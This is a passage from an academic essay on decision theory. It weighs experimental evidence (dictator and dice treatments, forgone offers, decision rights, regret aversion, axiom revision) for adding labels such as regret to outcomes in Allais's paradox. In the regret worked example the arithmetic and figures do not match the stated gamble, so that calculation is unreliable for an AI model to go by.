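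In one treatment, A made his own choice. In the other, an experimenter rolled two ten-sided dice in front of B to determine what A would do. People may resent dice that are likely to hurt them, so the experimenters matched the odds to the choices people made in an earlier study. The dice had a 27% chance of taking points from B, 13% of doing nothing and 60% of giving her points. B saw these figures in both treatments, so she had no reason to expect worse from a person than from the dice.

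B had to say in advance how she would respond to each of A's 13 possible moves, so we can see whether the same person both punishes and rewards, and whether she spends more when A takes more. Her answers also allow quite a sharp comparison with theories of equality, in which she cares only about her own points and the gap between hers and A's. Each point she spends on punishment reduces A's lead by 2, so under these theories she should spend as much after a hostile choice as after a roll of the dice that was equally bad for her.

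Falk and colleagues found that both punishments and rewards were substantially weaker when dice determined the choices. In that case, 30% of the subjects neither punished nor rewarded, while nobody did so when people made the choices. Each subject played only once, so this compares different people, but if the two groups were otherwise alike, about three in ten would stop responding altogether once nobody was to blame. But on average people still responded to the dice in the same direction, so they must also have cared about how the points ended up.

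The dislike of hostile treatment was common but not universal. When people made the choices, 40% of subjects both punished and rewarded, 21% only rewarded and 15% only punished. So a little over half were willing to pay to hurt someone who had treated them badly.

It isn't clear that the players who punished disliked being used. By the time B can punish A, he has already taken her points and she can't get them back, so she may just want to retaliate. Rejecting an offer in an ultimatum game is ambiguous too, because it deprives the proposer of his share. A better test of whether people dislike going along with somebody's scheme is what economists call an impunity game, in which the proposer keeps his share whatever the responder does. If she still rejects money offered by a person but accepts it when a die sets the offer, she isn't rejecting it to make the proposer poorer.

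### What else he could have offered

A responder may also care about what a proposer decided not to offer. Suppose he proposes to keep 8 of 10 points and give her 2. If his only alternative was an even split, he chose to enrich himself at her expense. If his only alternative was to keep all 10, he chose the more generous offer. In both cases she chooses between 2 points and nothing, and his payoffs are the same too.

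Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher (2003), in *On the Nature of Fair Behavior*, found that people reject identical offers at different rates depending on the other offers available to the proposer. A norm about which options the responder may take can't explain this unless it also refers to the proposer's options. The finding fits a habit that Falk and colleagues had mentioned in their earlier paper. Politicians and business leaders like to say that there is no alternative when they announce something unpopular, because people are less likely to blame them if they had no choice.

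Falk and colleagues take their result to cast doubt on defining an action's utility by its consequences alone. It does so if the consequences are just sums of money. But a defender of fine outcomes would distinguish "2 points from someone who could have split evenly" from "2 points from someone who could only have offered less", and the experiment gives him a reason to do so other than saving an axiom.

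It is still unclear exactly what the responder objects to. A proposer who passes up an even split reveals that he is greedy, and the responder may want to punish greedy people and not just greedy acts. An experimenter could separate these motives by giving her other evidence about his character while keeping his alternatives the same. Greed also differs from manipulation, since a proposer who openly takes most of the money takes advantage of his position without tricking anyone. Nadia's objection to the false deadline would therefore need its own experiment, comparing honest and deceptive sales pitches for the same product at the same price.

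### Paying to keep a decision

People might also dislike leaving a decision to someone else. This is difficult to measure because they also have an ordinary reason to keep control, since the other person may decide badly or in his own interest. Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014), in *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, developed a method for separating the dislike of delegating from this ordinary reason. They first found the point at which a person was indifferent between keeping a decision and delegating it. Each option gave her a lottery over sums of money. They then had her value the two lotteries with no decision attached.

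Suppose an agent is indifferent between keeping a decision and delegating it. Considering only the money, she values the lottery she faces if she keeps it at £50 and the one she faces if she delegates at £58. Keeping the decision must then be worth £8 to her. Her attitude to risk can't explain the difference, because her valuations of the lotteries already reflect it. Bartling and colleagues found that a large majority of their subjects valued decision rights beyond what those rights could earn them.

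People give up money to keep the right to make a decision, but they may do so because they dislike being under another person's control, enjoy having power, or want to rely on themselves. Ferreira, Hanaki and Tarroux (2020), in *On the roots of the intrinsic value of decision rights*, tried to distinguish these motives in experiments in France and Japan. Participants in both countries valued control for its own sake, and the only significant motive was self-reliance.

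People's reason for wanting to make a decision themselves affects how we should describe the outcome. If they dislike being under another person's control, they should find "£50, after someone else decided" worse than "£50, after a machine decided". If they want to rely on themselves, they should be reluctant to hand the decision to either. Ferreira and colleagues' results favour the second description. They also make it harder to use this research as evidence that people dislike manipulation, since a manipulator usually leaves the final decision to his victim and tries to influence how she makes it.

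### Whether she will find out

Regret theory compares what the agent got with what she would have got had she chosen differently. If she minds the feeling of regret, her choices should depend on whether she will find out how the other option turned out. We can test this by varying what she learns.

Suppose an agent can have £50 or toss a coin for £104 or nothing. She values money at face value, and learning that she missed out bothers her as much as losing a fifth of the amount she missed. If she tosses the coin and loses, she knows she could have had £50, so the toss is worth 52 − 0.5 × 10 = 47. If nobody will toss the coin unless she chooses it, the sure £50 is worth 50, and she takes it. If someone will toss it anyway and tell her the result, she has an even chance of learning that she could have had £54 more. The sure £50 is then worth only 50 − 0.5 × 10.8 = 44.6, so she should choose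 the toss.

In *Consequences of Regret Aversion*, Marcel Zeelenberg and colleagues (1996) asked people to choose between a safer and a riskier gamble. People always learned the result of the gamble they chose, but the experiment varied whether they expected to learn the result of the other one too. They were more inclined to choose the riskier gamble when they expected to learn its result either way, and more inclined to choose the safer gamble when they expected to learn that one's result either way. This supports the idea that people try to avoid regret, but it doesn't show that regret explains Allais's choices, which involve different gambles.

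We can extend the test to Allais's first choice. Someone who takes Q1 and draws ball 11 knows that P1 would have paid 100 million francs, because P1 always pays that. But someone who takes P1 learns that she missed 500 million only if we tell her that one of balls 1–10 came up. If her annoyance at missing it raises from 0.5 to 1.5 the regret she must feel on ball 11 to choose P1, as it did when 500 million was worth 1.15 times as much to her as 100 million, an agent whose regret is 1 will take P1 if she knows we will keep the draw secret and Q1 if she knows we will announce it.

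Someone who minds having taken an avoidable risk will take P1 whether or not the ball is announced, since the announcement doesn't change whether she took such a risk. This comparison could therefore separate two explanations that Allais's table can't. An agent who ignores the announcement may still regret what she did without wanting to know how things turned out, but then ordinary evidence about unpleasant feelings can't support the label on her outcome.

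### Second thoughts

People who make Allais's choices may just have made a mistake, which we could test by explaining the axiom to them and seeing whether they change their minds. In *Who Accepts Savage's Axiom?*, Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky (1974) gave people arguments about the Allais and Ellsberg problems and let them reconsider. The violations largely persisted, so inattention can't be the whole explanation, though people might also stick to an answer because they have already given it.

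In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Kirby Nielsen and John Rehbeck (2022) first asked people which axioms they wanted their decisions to satisfy, with incentives to answer carefully, and then gave them choices between lotteries. When someone's choices conflicted with an axiom she had endorsed, they let her revise either. Many people wanted to follow the axioms and changed their lottery choices to do so.

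These results are consistent, because Nielsen and Rehbeck showed people a conflict between their choices and a principle they had already endorsed, whereas Slovic and Tversky's subjects hadn't begun by endorsing it. If a person revises her choices to fit the axiom, as Savage did, that is some evidence that she sees no important difference between getting nothing after turning down a sure gain and getting nothing when there was no sure gain to turn down. If she did see one, she could have withdrawn her endorsement of the axiom, which ignores that difference. Adding "with regret" to her original outcomes would then excuse choices that she herself regards as mistakes.

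People who refuse to revise their choices are harder to interpret. One may mind having passed up a sure gain, which gives us a reason to split the outcome. Another may care about how the prizes are spread across the whole gamble, as Buchak's agents do. A third may think that the axiom has no authority. All three make the same choices, so we have to ask for their reasons.

This is close to what Mongin recommends, following Allais's suggestion about defining rationality experimentally. Experimenters should collect people's considered judgements as well as their choices, and pay special attention to those whose judgements show them to be rational. If these people endorse a rule for choosing, Mongin thinks that gives the rule some normative support. A few of Allais's followers attempted experiments of this kind in the 1970s. Mongin expects the proposal to shock anyone who wants to keep facts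 and values apart. Another difficulty is that if we count somebody as rational because she satisfies independence, her endorsement of independence gives it no further support. We therefore have to select people on other grounds, such as whether they understand the probabilities and can explain their reasons.

### Would asking her settle it?

Dreier's rule splits outcomes wherever the agent actually has a preference, so it is natural to ask her how she divides them. Baccelli and Mongin point out that this means asking both whether she can distinguish the outcomes as the theorist does and whether she ranks them as he supposes. For example, a guest might know which slice of cake it would be polite to take but not care about being polite.

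Baccelli and Mongin think that asking the agent can work in simple cases like Sen's, but that it is fruitless to ask someone who makes Allais's choices whether she treats "0" on ball 11 as a different outcome in Q1 and Q2. The theorist invented the table that labels outcomes "with regret" and "without regret", and the agent may not accept or even understand it. She could more easily say that she rejected Q1 because she would have regretted it. But from this answer we can't tell whether to add regret on ball 11 alone or on other balls too, or whether regret belongs in the outcomes at all. Baccelli and Mongin doubt that experiments would do any better.

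They are right about the questionnaire, but too pessimistic about experiments. Announcing the ball should change the choices of some people who feel regret on balls 1–10, but not of those who feel it only on ball 11. An experiment can distinguish these two descriptions even if the subject has never heard of either, though it can't distinguish descriptions that predict exactly the same choices, such as regret written into the outcome and the same regret subtracted from the value of the money.

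Baccelli and Mongin allow us to interpret people charitably, assuming the attitude that makes sense of their choices, when collecting evidence would be impractical or unnecessary. This seems harmless for the visitor who stays away after her host mentions cocaine, because her reason is obvious. It is riskier when several attitudes would make sense of the same choice, as in Allais's problem, and it cannot help us tell whether an agent is making an excuse.

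### Which labels have earned their place

The labels with the best independent support are those that record who caused an unequal division and what else that person could have done. When experimenters changed these circumstances but kept the payoffs the same, people behaved differently. There is also good evidence that many people value making a decision themselves. In both cases, the evidence for the preference doesn't rest on the violations of independence that it could be used to explain away.

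The evidence for regret is more limited. People respond to what they expect to learn, but the usual table for Allais's choices requires a particular amount of regret when a particular ball is drawn, and Allais's two choices can't confirm both the table and the theory it is supposed to protect. There is even less evidence for the label "having incurred an avoidable risk", unless the same person also pays to avoid such risks in other decisions, at a rate that fits her choices in Allais's problem.

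The idea that people have a special dislike of being the victim of a money pump remains largely speculative. If the professor is like the subjects who punished people more than dice, her dislike may protect her from a money pump run by the dean but not from one created by the badly designed website.
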